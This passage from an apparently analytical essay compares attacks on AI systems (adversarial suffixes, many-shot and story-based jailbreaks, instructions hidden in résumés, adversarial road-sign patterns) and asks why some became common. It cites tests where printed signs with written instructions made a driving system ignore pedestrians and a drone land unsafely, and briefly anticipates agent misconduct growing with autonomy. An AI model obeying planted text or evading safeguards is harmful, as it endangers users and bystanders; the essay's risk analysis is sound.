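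| Odd-character suffixes | High to invent, nothing to copy | People who want a forbidden answer | A chatbot | None | Apparently rare |
| Misconduct by agents | No attacker needed | Nobody | Whatever the developer allows | Working alone for longer | Undecided |

Effort does not separate the failures that became common from those that stayed rare very well, since pasting in a copied suffix takes almost none and writing a many-shot prompt takes some. Access doesn't either, because anyone can walk up to a stop sign. Motive explains why people hide instructions in résumés but don't hide patterns on stop signs. It doesn't explain the difference between pasting in suffixes and translating requests, because people who do either want the same answers.

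The availability of easier methods explains more about why some attacks stayed rare. A vandal can knock over a road sign instead of altering it to fool a vision system, and a chatbot user can get around safeguards by telling a story instead of adding an adversarial suffix. Gradual conversation is also easier than many-shot jailbreaking, which may therefore not have spread much outside laboratories. Someone who wants to control another person's agent has fewer alternatives to planting text where the agent will read it.

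The clearest difference between the two groups is that the first three failures all depended on an ability that developers were improving because customers wanted it, and the two apparently rare ones did not. But five settled cases are very few, and calling many-shot jailbreaking settled is generous. A feature assigned at random to three of the five would match the first three failures one time in ten. With four such features, the chance that at least one would match is about one in three. So the pattern is a hypothesis to test on a proper list of failures.

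Misconduct by agents will probably become more common as developers let agents work longer with more access, unless safeguards improve faster. Attacks using road signs could also return in a different form, because newer driving systems use models that can read. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes tests in which signs carrying written instructions made a driving system ignore pedestrians in 81.8% of cases and made a drone land on an unsafe roof 92% of the time. These signs are closer to indirect prompt injection than to the adversarial patterns of 2017. Most people still have no reason to confuse a car, but a thief might well have a reason to divert a delivery drone.
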